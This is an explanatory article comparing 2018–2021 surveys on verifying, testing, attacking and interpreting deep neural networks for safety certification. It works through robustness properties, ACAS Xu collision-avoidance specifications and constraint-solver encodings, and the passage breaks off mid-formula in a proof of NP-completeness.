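# Surveys that combine neural network verification, testing, adversarial defence and interpretability

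## What are these surveys, and why do they join four fields?

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers learned from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups wrote long reviews of how a maker might show that a network is safe enough to use. Carmakers and aircraft firms were then considering such networks for cameras, flight controllers and collision-avoidance systems. The reviews drew on four fields. Researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property. Testers run a network on chosen inputs and look for failures. Researchers in adversarial attack and defence look for small changes to an input that make a network answer wrongly, and for ways to make networks resist them. Interpretability researchers try to explain why a network gave a particular answer.

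In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) put verification, testing, adversarial defence and interpretability into a single framework. They took the framework from the way authorities already approve cars and aircraft.

### A network as a function

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as a score for each label the photograph might deserve. In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed "activation function" σ to the total:

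output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The most important activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, the inputs 3 and 1 give a total of 4, so the unit outputs 4. The inputs 1 and 3 give a total of −2, so it outputs 0. The graph of a ReLU is a straight line with one bend, and a network of ReLUs is a function built from flat pieces, a structure that verification tools use heavily.

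If Wₖ is the matrix of layer k's weights and bₖ is the vector of its biases, the layer computes fₖ(x) = ReLU(Wₖx + bₖ). The network is the composition of its layers, f(x) = f_K(…f₂(f₁(x))), usually without the ReLU at the last step. A classifier returns the label with the highest score. A network is called "deep" if it has several layers between input and output.

Training adjusts a network's weights and biases until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and developers usually freeze them afterwards. Zhang and Li (2020), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, point out that a frozen network behaves deterministically, so engineers can analyse it before release, while a network that keeps learning in operation needs checks at run time. Developers can read every weight in a frozen network, but people still call it a black box because there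 may be hundreds of millions of weights and reading them does not show how the network will behave.

### How conventional software gets certified

In certification, a third party gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) names the main standards for safety-related software: IEC 61508 for electronic systems in general, its adaptation ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for airborne systems.

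For cars, engineers following ISO 26262 start by listing what could go wrong with a function, such as an emergency brake firing on an empty motorway. They then rate how likely the car is to be in a situation where the fault matters, how well a driver could control the outcome, and how severe the harm would be (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018, *Safely Entering the Deep*). The ratings combine into an integrity level from A to D. A function at level D needs the most rigorous development and checking, while one below A needs only ordinary quality management. The required work includes inspecting the source code and measuring how much of it the tests have exercised. At the end, the maker presents a safety case, an argument that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence collected during development shows they are met.

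Aviation has a stricter rule for tests, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Suppose a program brakes if an obstacle is close *and* the vehicle is moving. Testers must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. Three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to try every combination. The rule works because the programmer wrote out each condition separately, and each one traces back to the requirements.

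Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 also highly recommends formal methods for systems at high integrity levels, since a mathematical proof that a system meets its requirements is strong evidence of correctness. The version they reviewed did not recommend artificial intelligence at all.

### Why learned systems fit this badly

Programmers build conventional software deductively, by writing rules as code, whereas training derives a neural network's rules inductively from data. Tambon and colleagues conclude that a specification must therefore cover the training data and the learning process as well as the code, so most existing standards do not apply. In 2021, they knew of no certification method for software that learns, in the strict sense of certification by a third party.

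Traditional software checks reveal little about a neural network. Someone who reads the source code of a pedestrian detector finds a loop of multiplications and additions, and nothing about pedestrians. Code coverage is also uninformative, because processing a single photograph runs nearly every line of that loop, so one test gives almost full coverage. What the network has learned is stored in its weights, and no single weight corresponds to a clause in a requirements document. Developers use a network because nobody can describe in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so training examples take the place of a line-by-line specification.

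Learned systems are also harder to test than ordinary programs, whose correct output someone knows beforehand. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) describe how testers of learned systems usually have to pay people to label the answers. Many of the bugs these testers report are false alarms because they lack a reliable "oracle", meaning whatever decides if an output is correct. A network can also cause harm without any fault in the traditional sense, by doing what it learned to do in a situation its makers did not foresee. The car industry's supplementary standard ISO/PAS 21448 covers such hazards, but Tambon and colleagues found in it no strict criteria for problems specific to machine learning, such as adversarial examples.

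Practitioners saw the difficulty early. In six workshops with the Swedish automotive industry, Borg and colleagues collected questions that ISO 26262 left open: whether a network counts as a software unit or a component, whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure with a permitted rate, and what complete test coverage would mean. In the summer of 2017 they also surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from the car and aerospace industries. Twenty-nine expected machine learning in safety-critical applications to be important to their organisations, but only ten thought their organisations were well prepared to check it. The respondents were a convenience sample, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning, so the figures are better evidence of the mood in safety engineering than of the state of the industry.

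### The Huang survey and its formula

Huang and colleagues posted the first version of their survey in December 2018 and kept extending it. The fourth version covered 178 papers. The fifth and last, of June 2020, covered 202, most of them published after 2017. The survey appeared that summer as a 35-page article in the journal *Computer Science Review*. In 2023 Huang and a partly different group applied the approach to large language models.

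The eight authors came from British universities and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK defence ministry. Dstl and EPSRC, the public funder of engineering research, each paid for part of the work. Several authors had a background in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs. Two of them, Xiaowei Huang and Min Wu, had already co-written *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2017), which presented a way to verify image classifiers at a leading formal methods conference. Others worked on machine learning. Five of the eight had also co-written both DeepConcolic, a tool that generates tests for networks, and a tool that evaluates how robust networks are to changes in a few pixels. The authors were reviewing fields they worked in, which helps explain the survey's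 breadth and is also a reason to compare their selection with that of other reviewers.

Their central definition fits on one line:

Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation

Huang and colleagues took both terms from established industries. Certification happens before a product goes into use, when its maker demonstrates to an authority, such as Europe's aviation safety agency, that the product's behaviour meets a set of high-level requirements. Explanation happens whenever someone needs it during the product's life. A manual tells users what behaviour to expect, and if the product does something unexpected, investigators work out what happened and write a formal report. The plus sign means that a user can trust a system if an authority has certified it and people can also explain its behaviour.

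This definition relies on an analogy that assumes people agree on what correct behaviour is. Engineers have agreed on this for aircraft, so an aircraft maker can demonstrate it, but there is little such agreement for a network that recognises pedestrians. The comparison with a manual and an accident report is also a stretch. Those documents describe how a whole product behaves and why it failed, while many interpretability methods mark the parts of one input that influenced one output. An investigator might well use such a result, but it would supply only a small part of the report.

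Each of the four fields gets a job from the formula:

- **Verification** serves certification. Given a network and a property, for instance that the label stays the same under any sufficiently small change to a certain photograph, a verifier answers yes, ideally with a proof, or produces a counterexample. Where an exact answer costs too much, an answer with a stated error bound may do. The weakness is scale, since exact methods handled only small networks.
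- **Testing** serves certification too, with weaker evidence at a lower price. Testers run many inputs, often chosen to meet a coverage criterion, and either find failures or build up support for a safety argument. Testing can cope with much larger networks, but a clean result does not prove that no failure exists.
- **Interpretability** serves explanation, for users who want to know the reason for a decision and for investigators after a failure.
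- **Adversarial attack and defence** has no direct place on either side of the plus sign.

Huang and colleagues write that attacks and defences cannot directly certify a network because their results do not amount to clear assurance evidence. A successful attack proves that a network is vulnerable at one input, but a failed attack may just have been a poor one. A defence that stops current attacks may also fail against later ones. Huang and colleagues still review the field because it gives insight to people who design certification techniques.

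One reason to cover the four fields together is that they were largely studying the same event. Suppose someone changes a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, and the network now reads it as a speed limit sign. The altered photograph is the counterexample a verifier searches for. It is also a failed test, a successful attack, and an example of the kind of mistake an interpretability researcher would want to explain. A survey of verification that ignored attacks would omit the quickest known way to refute the properties that verifiers try to prove.

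### How the other surveys divide the ground

Other reviewers defined the scope of the subject differently at about the same time. Xiang, Musau and colleagues, who wrote *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (2018), study cyber-physical systems, in which software controls machinery. They think it unrealistic that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous vehicle, and compare the task to proving every desirable behaviour of a microprocessor with billions of transistors. They therefore put much of their hope in architectures that monitor the system while it runs and intervene when it is about to break a rule. The workshops of Borg and colleagues led to a similar idea, a "safety cage" around the network that detects unfamiliar inputs and hands control to conventional software. Both proposals move part of the work of ensuring safety from before deployment,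 where the Huang formula puts certification, to the time when the system is running.

The table sets the six surveys side by side.

| Survey | Date | Method | Papers | Techniques covered | Intended systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | October 2018 | Narrative review | No count given (159 references) | Verification, testing, adversarial defence, safe reinforcement learning, run-time monitoring | Autonomous cyber-physical systems |
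| Borg and colleagues | 2018 | Citation tracing from 14 starting papers, six workshops, survey of 49 practitioners | 64 | Formal methods, control theory, probabilistic methods, test design, process guidelines | Cars, with lessons from aerospace |
| Huang and colleagues | December 2018, final version June 2020 | Narrative review | 202 | Verification, testing, attack and defence, interpretability | Deep neural networks in general |
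| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Keyword search, citation tracing, letters to authors | 144 | Testing of data, code and models for correctness, robustness, fairness and other properties | Machine learning in general |
| Zhang and Li | 2020 | Systematic review, starting from 950 search results | 83 | Robustness, failure resilience, test completeness, safety properties, interpretability | Safety-critical control software |
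| Tambon and colleagues | 2021 | Systematic review of seven databases | 217 | Robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification and testing, safe reinforcement learning, whole certification proposals | Transport, chiefly cars and aircraft |

Three surveys cover all four fields: Huang and colleagues, Zhang and Li, and Tambon and colleagues. Tambon and colleagues leave security aside, so they treat adversarial examples as a robustness problem. Xiang and colleagues cover three of the fields and have no section on interpretability. Zhang and colleagues cover only testing, including tests for adversarial robustness, and refer readers to Xiang's survey for verification. They found only a few papers that tested interpretability. The review by Borg and colleagues presents verification and testing as solutions, and adversarial attacks and the opacity of networks as challenges.

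The surveys that cover the same four fields differ on what counts towards certification. Tambon and colleagues make explainability a pillar of certification alongside robustness, under which they place the training methods that others would call defences. On their view, an authority would look at explanations before approving a product. Under the Huang formula, an authority could certify a network that nobody can explain, though the network would not count as trustworthy. A regulator's choice between these views would determine whether a maker who cannot explain a network gets a licence.

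The evidence base was narrower than the paper counts suggest. Of the 144 papers that Zhang and colleagues collected, around 120 concerned supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only one tested reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to act. Ninety-three focused on correctness and robustness. The literature was also very young, with 85 per cent of the papers dating from 2016 or later. Aerospace was an exception. Borg and colleagues found an earlier wave of 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly on neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and urged carmakers to learn from that work.

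They also matched the solutions proposed in their 64 papers to the challenges being addressed. The solutions most often addressed the opacity of the models, followed by the vast number of possible inputs. None addressed how to specify what a learned system must do.

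## Which properties do they treat as certifiable?

A verifier needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Huang and colleagues define four properties that can serve as specifications for a neural network. Each describes how the output behaves while the input stays within a limited region, usually set by limiting how far the input may move.

### Measuring the size of a change

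An input is a list of n numbers, which Huang and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. If someone alters the input, let cᵢ be the change in the i-th number. Four measures of the whole change are common:

- L0 = how many of the cᵢ are not zero
- L1 = |c₁| + |c₂| + … + |cₙ|
- L2 = √(c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance
- L∞ ("L-infinity") = the largest of the |cᵢ|

The table applies them to a greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

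| Change to the picture | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| A pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel | 784 | 784 | 28 | 1 |

Under L∞ the brightening is the smallest of the three changes, while under the other measures the single-pixel change is the smallest. A guarantee for one measure may therefore cover few of the changes that are small under another. L0 obeys the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, although Huang and colleagues write that it does not. L0 is not a true norm because doubling every change leaves the count the same.

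A norm ball is the set of all inputs within distance d of a given input x:

η(x, Lₚ, d) = { x̂ : ‖x̂ − x‖ₚ ≤ d }

With two inputs and the L∞ measure, this "ball" is a square with sides of length 2d.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

m = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

The margin m is the score for class A minus the score for class B. The network outputs A if m is at least 0, and B otherwise. At the input (0.6, 0.4), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.2, so m is 0.5 and the output is A.

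The formula for the margin has two linear pieces. When x₁ is at least x₂, the margin is 2x₂ − 0.3. When x₁ is smaller, h₂ is zero and the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.3.

### The four properties

Local robustness means that the network gives the same label to every input in a region η. Writing f_l(x) for the score of label l, the requirement is:

there is a label l such that, for every x in η and every label j, f_l(x) ≥ f_j(x)

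The formula that Huang and colleagues print puts "for every x" before "there is a label l". Every network satisfies that version, because some label always has the highest score for a given x. Their prose explanation has the right order, which requires a single label l for every x in η. They also define a targeted form, in which the network must not give one particular label anywhere in η.

The L∞ ball of radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.4) is the square where x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ from 0.2 to 0.6. The example network's margin on this square is smallest where x₂ is 0.2, and its value there is 0.1. The network therefore answers A throughout the square and is locally robust on it.

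Output reachability concerns the exact set of outputs that a region can produce:

Reach(f, η) = { f(x) : x ∈ η }

In the example, this is the range of margins from 0.1 to 0.9. The verification question is whether Reach(f, η) equals a given set Y. If it does, no output falls outside Y, and each member of Y is the output for some input.

The interval property is easier to establish, because it allows overshoot. It asks for a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, that includes every reachable output:

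Interval(f, η) ⊇ { f(x) : x ∈ η }

The range from 0.1 to 0.9 is the tightest such set here. The range from −0.3 to 1.1 also satisfies the definition, but it contains negative margins, so it cannot show that the label is constant.

The Lipschitzian property limits how steeply the output can change. For any two inputs u and v in the region, divide the difference between their outputs by the distance between them, and take the largest ratio possible:

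Lips(f, η, Lₚ) = sup |f(u) − f(v)| / ‖u − v‖ₚ

This number is the Lipschitz constant, which is 2 for the example network under L∞. On the piece where x₁ is larger, raising x₂ by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.2. On the other piece, raising both inputs by 0.1 also raises it by 0.2.

### Getting one property from another

A Lipschitz constant directly gives an interval for the output, from f(x) − Lips × d to f(x) + Lips × d for all inputs within distance d of x. In the example this is 0.5 ± 2 × 0.2, or 0.1 to 0.9, which happens to match the exact range. For most networks the interval is wider than the exact range, because the slope is steepest in only part of the region. The reachable set also gives an interval, which is the smallest convex set containing it. Computing the exact reachable set from a Lipschitz constant requires a more complex algorithm.

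Both the reachable set and an interval can establish local robustness. The verifier checks whether the whole set lies in the region where label l wins, meaning y_l ≥ y_j for every other label j. Because this region is convex, the tightest interval works as well as the reachable set, and only a looser interval can fail to prove that a robust network is robust. The reverse does not hold, because a constant label does not determine the range of the scores or their slope.

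Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the label cannot change, here 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. This is also the largest safe distance, because a change of 0.25 can lower x₂ to 0.15 and the margin to zero, and any larger change can produce B. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides by Huang, calls the distance to the nearest adversarial example the "maximum safe radius". Its value depends on the distance measure. Under L0, changing a single number is enough to produce B if that number is x₂, but no change to x₁ alone is enough.

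Local robustness dominates the survey because the other properties convert into it. Huang and colleagues summarise verification in a list of 23 entries, marking which properties each method handles. Twenty-two have a mark for robustness, 21 for intervals, 13 for reachability and five for the Lipschitzian property. The one entry without a robustness mark estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients, which its inventors wanted for estimating the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Huang's slides list "safety problems other than robustness" as future work.

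### How a human judgement became a distance

None of the four formulas refers to people, yet the survey's account of safety starts with them. Huang and colleagues define erroneous behaviour as a disagreement between the network f and a "human decision oracle" H, a function that returns the scores a person would give:

argmaxⱼ fⱼ(x) ≠ argmaxⱼ Hⱼ(x)

They then define an adversarial example. It starts from an input x on which the network and the person agree, and it is a second input x̂ that meets three conditions:

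1. The person gives x̂ the same label as x.
2. The distance between x and x̂ is at most d.
3. The network gives x̂ a different label from x.

Nobody can write H down as a formula, and a tester can ask a person about one picture but not about every picture in a norm ball. In an example about traffic lights, Huang and colleagues therefore approximate H by assuming that two inputs a very small distance apart deserve the same label. The first condition then follows from the second, so the check no longer requires H, only whether the network's label changes anywhere in the ball.

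Huang and colleagues define a test oracle only for local robustness, because all the testing methods in their survey relate to that property. Given a set of correctly labelled inputs, a test case passes if each of its inputs lies within distance d of some member of the set.

This condition does not depend on the network's output. Suppose D contains only (0.6, 0.4), labelled A, and d is 0.3. The input (0.6, 0.12) meets the condition, although its margin is −0.06 and the network answers B. Earlier in the survey, Huang and colleagues describe an oracle as a mechanism that determines whether a network behaves correctly, but this one cannot do that by itself. They probably mean that a test input close to a member of D should take that member's label, and that the tester then compares the network's answer with this label. Even so, the definition does not settle which label to use when the input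 is close to two members of D with different labels.

### What the replacement loses

A network that gives every input the same fixed scores, with A the highest, is locally robust at every input and has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it is wrong on every input that should not be labelled A. Researchers usually avoid the most obvious form of this problem by starting from a correctly classified sample and requiring its label throughout the ball, as in the definition given in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). The label that is right at the centre may still be wrong near the edge. If people would call an input A only when x₂ is above 0.3, then (0.6, 0.25) should be B, and a proof that the example network answers A everywhere within 0.2 of (0.6, 0.4) also proves that it misclassifies (0.6, 0.25).

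People's judgements of similarity also do not follow pixel distance. The shifted stripes in the table look almost the same as before, although every pixel has changed by the largest possible amount. Two of Huang and colleagues' examples of unsafe behaviour are also hard to measure by pixel distance. In one, rain in a driving scene makes a controller turn left instead of right, and rain affects much of a picture. The other involves misspelt words in a medical record, and a spelling mistake has no natural size in pixels. Local robustness can be defined over any region, so a maker could ask for a constant label on all rainy versions of a photograph, but someone would first have to define that set. Huang and colleagues accept that the field may need better measures. They mention structural similarity, a measure designed for comparing images, but note that it takes a lot of computation and is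 awkward to use with methods that need gradients.

A guarantee around one input also does not carry over to others. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex, an early verifier for ReLU networks, to check a collision-avoidance network at five arbitrary inputs. For three of them, the label stayed constant up to a distance of 0.1, the largest they tested. For the other two, it stayed constant up to 0.025, but there was an adversarial example within 0.05. They concluded that engineers would have to set the acceptable distance for each input individually.

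*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that designers want to know about all the "relevant" balls, but there is no formal description of them. The usual substitute is the set of balls around a test set, which covers very little of the input space. With two input dimensions, a ball of radius 0.2 can fill 16 per cent of the space. With 784 pixels, it fills at most 0.4⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻³¹². This fraction exaggerates the problem because most of the space is visual noise, but a new photograph of a stop sign will normally also lie outside every small ball around the old ones.

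One could instead require robustness at all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues do this by limiting how much the scores change. Whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each score may differ by at most ε. They do not require the label to stay the same, because a chain of steps of length d connects any two inputs, and if no such step changed the label, the network would give every input the same one. The margin of the example network meets the requirement on scores with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, since its slope never exceeds 2. Checking this requirement involves two copies of the network side by side, over the whole input space, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

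### Rules for avoiding a collision

The main experiments in *Reluplex* used another kind of specification, for neural networks from ACAS Xu. This system, which is under development, tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers stored precomputed advice in a very large table, which engineers later replaced with neural networks about a thousandth of its size. There are 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are level with each other. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

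Katz and colleagues checked ten rules. Two forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and both held on all 42 networks to which they applied. Another requires a strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and it held on the one network they tested. The verifier timed out on a rule that forbids strong turns when the aircraft are far apart vertically. A rule on what may follow a "weak left" advisory failed. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

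The most instructive failure involved the rule that "clear of conflict" must not get the worst score when an intruder is distant and much slower. The rule failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. According to Katz and colleagues, this behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The counterexamples had exposed a mistake in the specification. Experts can misjudge even a rule about seven physical quantities, so a failed proof should prompt a second look at the rule as well as the network.

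These rules have the same form as the properties defined in the Huang survey. "Never advise clear of conflict" is targeted local robustness, and a ceiling on a score is an interval property. However, an engineer chose each region because it describes a flight situation, such as an intruder dead ahead and closing, and the network's answers can be compared with the original table. A norm ball around a photograph doesn't describe a situation in this way, and there is no table of right answers for photographs.

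Even so, the rules cover only single decisions. A collision also depends on how the aircraft responds to a turn and on what the networks advise a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They generously assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from states with the aircraft at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally, looking for a path from a safe start. They found such paths for the original networks, so a system could satisfy the rules about single decisions and still fail to avoid collisions.

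### Properties of other kinds

Around the time of the first Huang survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Seshia, Desai and colleagues, collected the properties that researchers had stated or implied for neural networks. Robustness is one of about ten classes, and the table gives several of the others.

| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | If the input satisfies P, the output satisfies Q | The rules for ACAS Xu |
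| Semantic invariance | Inputs that are equivalent for the task get the same output | A car detector gives the same answer wherever the car is in the picture |
| Monotonicity | If x ≤ x′, then f(x) ≤ f(x′) | With all else equal, a higher income never turns a loan approval into a refusal |
| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar outputs | Two applicants with similar finances get similar decisions |
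| Demographic parity | The probability of an outcome does not depend on a sensitive attribute | The approval rate is the same for men and women |
| Distributional assumption | Inputs come from a stated probability distribution | A camera meets only conditions like those in its training data |
| Temporal property | A condition holds throughout a sequence of steps | A car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles while it moves |

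The example network is monotonic, which is one of these properties. Neither piece of its margin, 2x₂ − 0.3 or x₁ + x₂ − 0.3, decreases when an input increases. This algebra proves the property for all inputs, including those outside the balls already checked.

Seshia and colleagues also sort properties by the evidence needed to refute them. One bad input refutes local robustness at a fixed point, but refuting monotonicity requires comparing two runs. Computer scientists call properties that involve several runs hyperproperties. In theory, those that involve pairs of runs are not much harder to check than ordinary properties. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) shows how to express global robustness, limits on the Lipschitz constant and a form of fairness as hyperproperties. The method encodes the conditions on inputs and outputs as small neural networks.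 Demographic parity is harder to express this way because it concerns probabilities over a whole population.

Industry wanted more than input-output properties. A French working group with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the railway company SNCF and others asked what a learned system would need to be certified. Its white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), lists eight "high-level properties": auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Local robustness, meaning equivalent responses to similar inputs, is only part of one of these, robustness, which also has a global part, performing the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Several of the others, such as auditability and data quality, describe how a maker built and documented the system, so nobody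 could prove them from the weights.

The working group considered its eight properties necessary but not sufficient. It said that anyone basing a certificate on a list of properties must show that the list covers everything the certificate is for, and that there was no consensus on such a list. Local robustness alone falls far short of full coverage. The white paper also lists specifiability, the extent to which requirements can describe a system correctly and completely, as one of seven major challenges for certifying learned systems.

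### Why perception resists specification

Perception tasks are especially hard to specify, because nobody can say in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about telling dogs from cats, and adds that anyone who could write such a description would probably not need a neural network. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to specify a task that imitates human perception.

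They suggest specifying the whole machine instead. For example, an emergency braking system must keep the car more than a minimum distance Δ from every obstacle while the car is moving. An engineer can state this rule exactly without defining what an obstacle looks like. But it is hard for a verifier to connect the rule to the camera, because the network receives pixels, not distances. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on the network's inputs from this rule, but they describe these as a guide to where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

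They also propose "semantic robustness". An engineer describes a scene by meaningful features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and a procedure R renders the scene s as a picture R(s). The requirement is that similar scenes lead to similar outputs:

if s ≈ s′, then f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

Defining a property by changes to the scene, which a renderer R turns into images, comes much closer to what people care about than a norm ball does. Moving a pedestrian half a metre changes many pixels but is a small change to the scene. However, a proof would cover only the images that R can produce, and a real camera with a dirty lens may produce others.

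Huang and colleagues name the lack of specifications as an obstacle to progress, and suggest deriving them from the training data, for example by studying how samples are scattered across the input space. That would at least be practical, but the network learned its behaviour from the same data, so the specifications could repeat the data's gaps and labelling errors.

### Specification since 2025

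Verification work still focuses mainly on local robustness. *Verification of Non-linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) described verification as mostly limited to requirements that the output stay the same under certain changes to the input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification* (2026) still calls local robustness the most widely studied property, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as the specification that most existing work considers. The latter also presents a method for checking global robustness by comparing runs of a network.

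There has been more progress on ways to write properties down. Huang and colleagues had called for a general specification language, like those that exist for software with many parallel processes. Bollig's lecture notes set out such a language for neural networks. It combines linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not" and quantifiers such as "for every x" with statements of the form "network N turns x into y". It can express robustness, a form of fairness, invariance to the order of the inputs, and agreement between a large network and a smaller replacement. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can decide whether any sentence in the language is true, although Bollig does not claim that it would be fast. Other researchers use written properties during training, because even very accurate networks often fail simple properties they were not trained to satisfy. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics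 using Dependent Type Theory* (2026) concerns logics that turn a precondition and postcondition into a numerical penalty, so that training can push a network towards satisfying them.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) extends the set of properties furthest. It formalises eight that a certifier might care about and works out how hard several of them are to check. For ReLU networks, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness, which requires that changing a protected attribute would not change the decision, are exactly as hard to check as the interval property. Wurm shows that existing interval checkers can decide both without modification. A lack of tools is therefore not the main reason such specifications are rare in practice.

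The absence of backdoors is harder to certify than local robustness. A backdoor is a hidden response, planted through the training data, that a particular pattern in the input triggers. A verifier can refute local robustness by finding one bad input, but to find a backdoor it must find one pattern that works on every input in a set, and checking each candidate pattern is itself a verification problem. For patterns built from a finite set of values, Wurm proves that finding a backdoor belongs to a higher complexity class than checking robustness. Unless the hierarchy of these classes collapses, which few theorists expect, no reasonable number of robustness checks can replace the search.

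Safety under faults in the stored weights is even harder to verify. Radiation or a deliberate attack can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and a certifier may want to know if any small error like this could make the network unsafe. In all the properties in the Huang survey, the weights are fixed and only the input varies. If the weights vary too, the verifier has to handle products of unknown quantities. Wurm proves that this makes verification hard even for networks without ReLUs, for which all previously studied verification problems are easy.

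## What can be proved about a neural network?

Huang and colleagues sort verification methods by the strength of the guarantee they give. A deterministic guarantee is a definite yes or no. A one-sided guarantee is a bound, such as a number that the margin never falls below. Converging bounds approach the true value from above and below. A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability. This ordering suits certification, because an authority has to decide how much to rely on a result.

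Verifiers also differ in soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and a complete one resolves every query if given enough time. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns no result, which wastes the user's time, while an unsound one can lead an authority to approve a network that lacks the required property.

Every method must show that the example network outputs A for all inputs within L∞ distance 0.2 of (0.6, 0.4). This property holds, but the methods differ in whether they can prove it and how much computation they need.

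### Deterministic guarantees from constraint solvers

Linear programming finds the smallest or largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities, and computers do it quickly. A ReLU is not linear, but a variable that can only be 0 or 1 can choose between its two linear pieces. Adding such variables turns the problem into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). For a unit with total z and output h, Huang and colleagues give an encoding that Lomuscio and Maganti proposed in 2017:

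h ≥ z

h ≤ z + M·t

h ≥ 0

h ≤ M·(1 − t)

The variable t is either 0 or 1, and M is a constant at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take. If t is 0, the first two lines force h to equal z, which therefore cannot be negative. If t is 1, the last two lines force h to be 0, and the first line then requires z to be 0 or less. Together, the four inequalities describe the ReLU exactly.

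In the example square x₁ + x₂ is always positive, so h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and only h₂ needs a switch. The solver minimises x₁ + x₂ − h₂ − 0.3. The smallest value is 0.1 when t is 0, where x₂ is 0.2, and 0.5 when t is 1, at (0.4, 0.4). The exact minimum is therefore 0.1, and the property holds because this is not negative. At distance 0.3 the same calculation would give −0.1 and a counterexample, for example (0.6, 0.1).

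If the constant M is too small, the inequalities rule out some of what the network actually does, and a "proof" may be false. Huang and colleagues write that M can be treated as infinite. This works in theory, but a very large M is risky in practice because solvers usually accept a value such as 0.000001 as zero. If M is a billion, that error in t lets h exceed z by 1,000.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers get the same kind of answer by combining a search through logical cases with arithmetic. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues used on the collision-avoidance networks, first solves the linear constraints as if the ReLUs were absent. It then repairs the units whose outputs break the ReLU rule, splitting the problem into cases where necessary. Sherlock, a tool from 2018, alternates between following the gradient to a low output nearby and using a MILP solver to check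 whether any input in the region gives a lower one.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A unit needs no switch if its total keeps the same sign throughout the region. Each remaining unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Solvers can discard most patterns without examining them, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

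Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard search problems, including the satisfiability of logical formulas. The proof turns a formula into a network. Take the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression

1 − ReLU(c − a − b)

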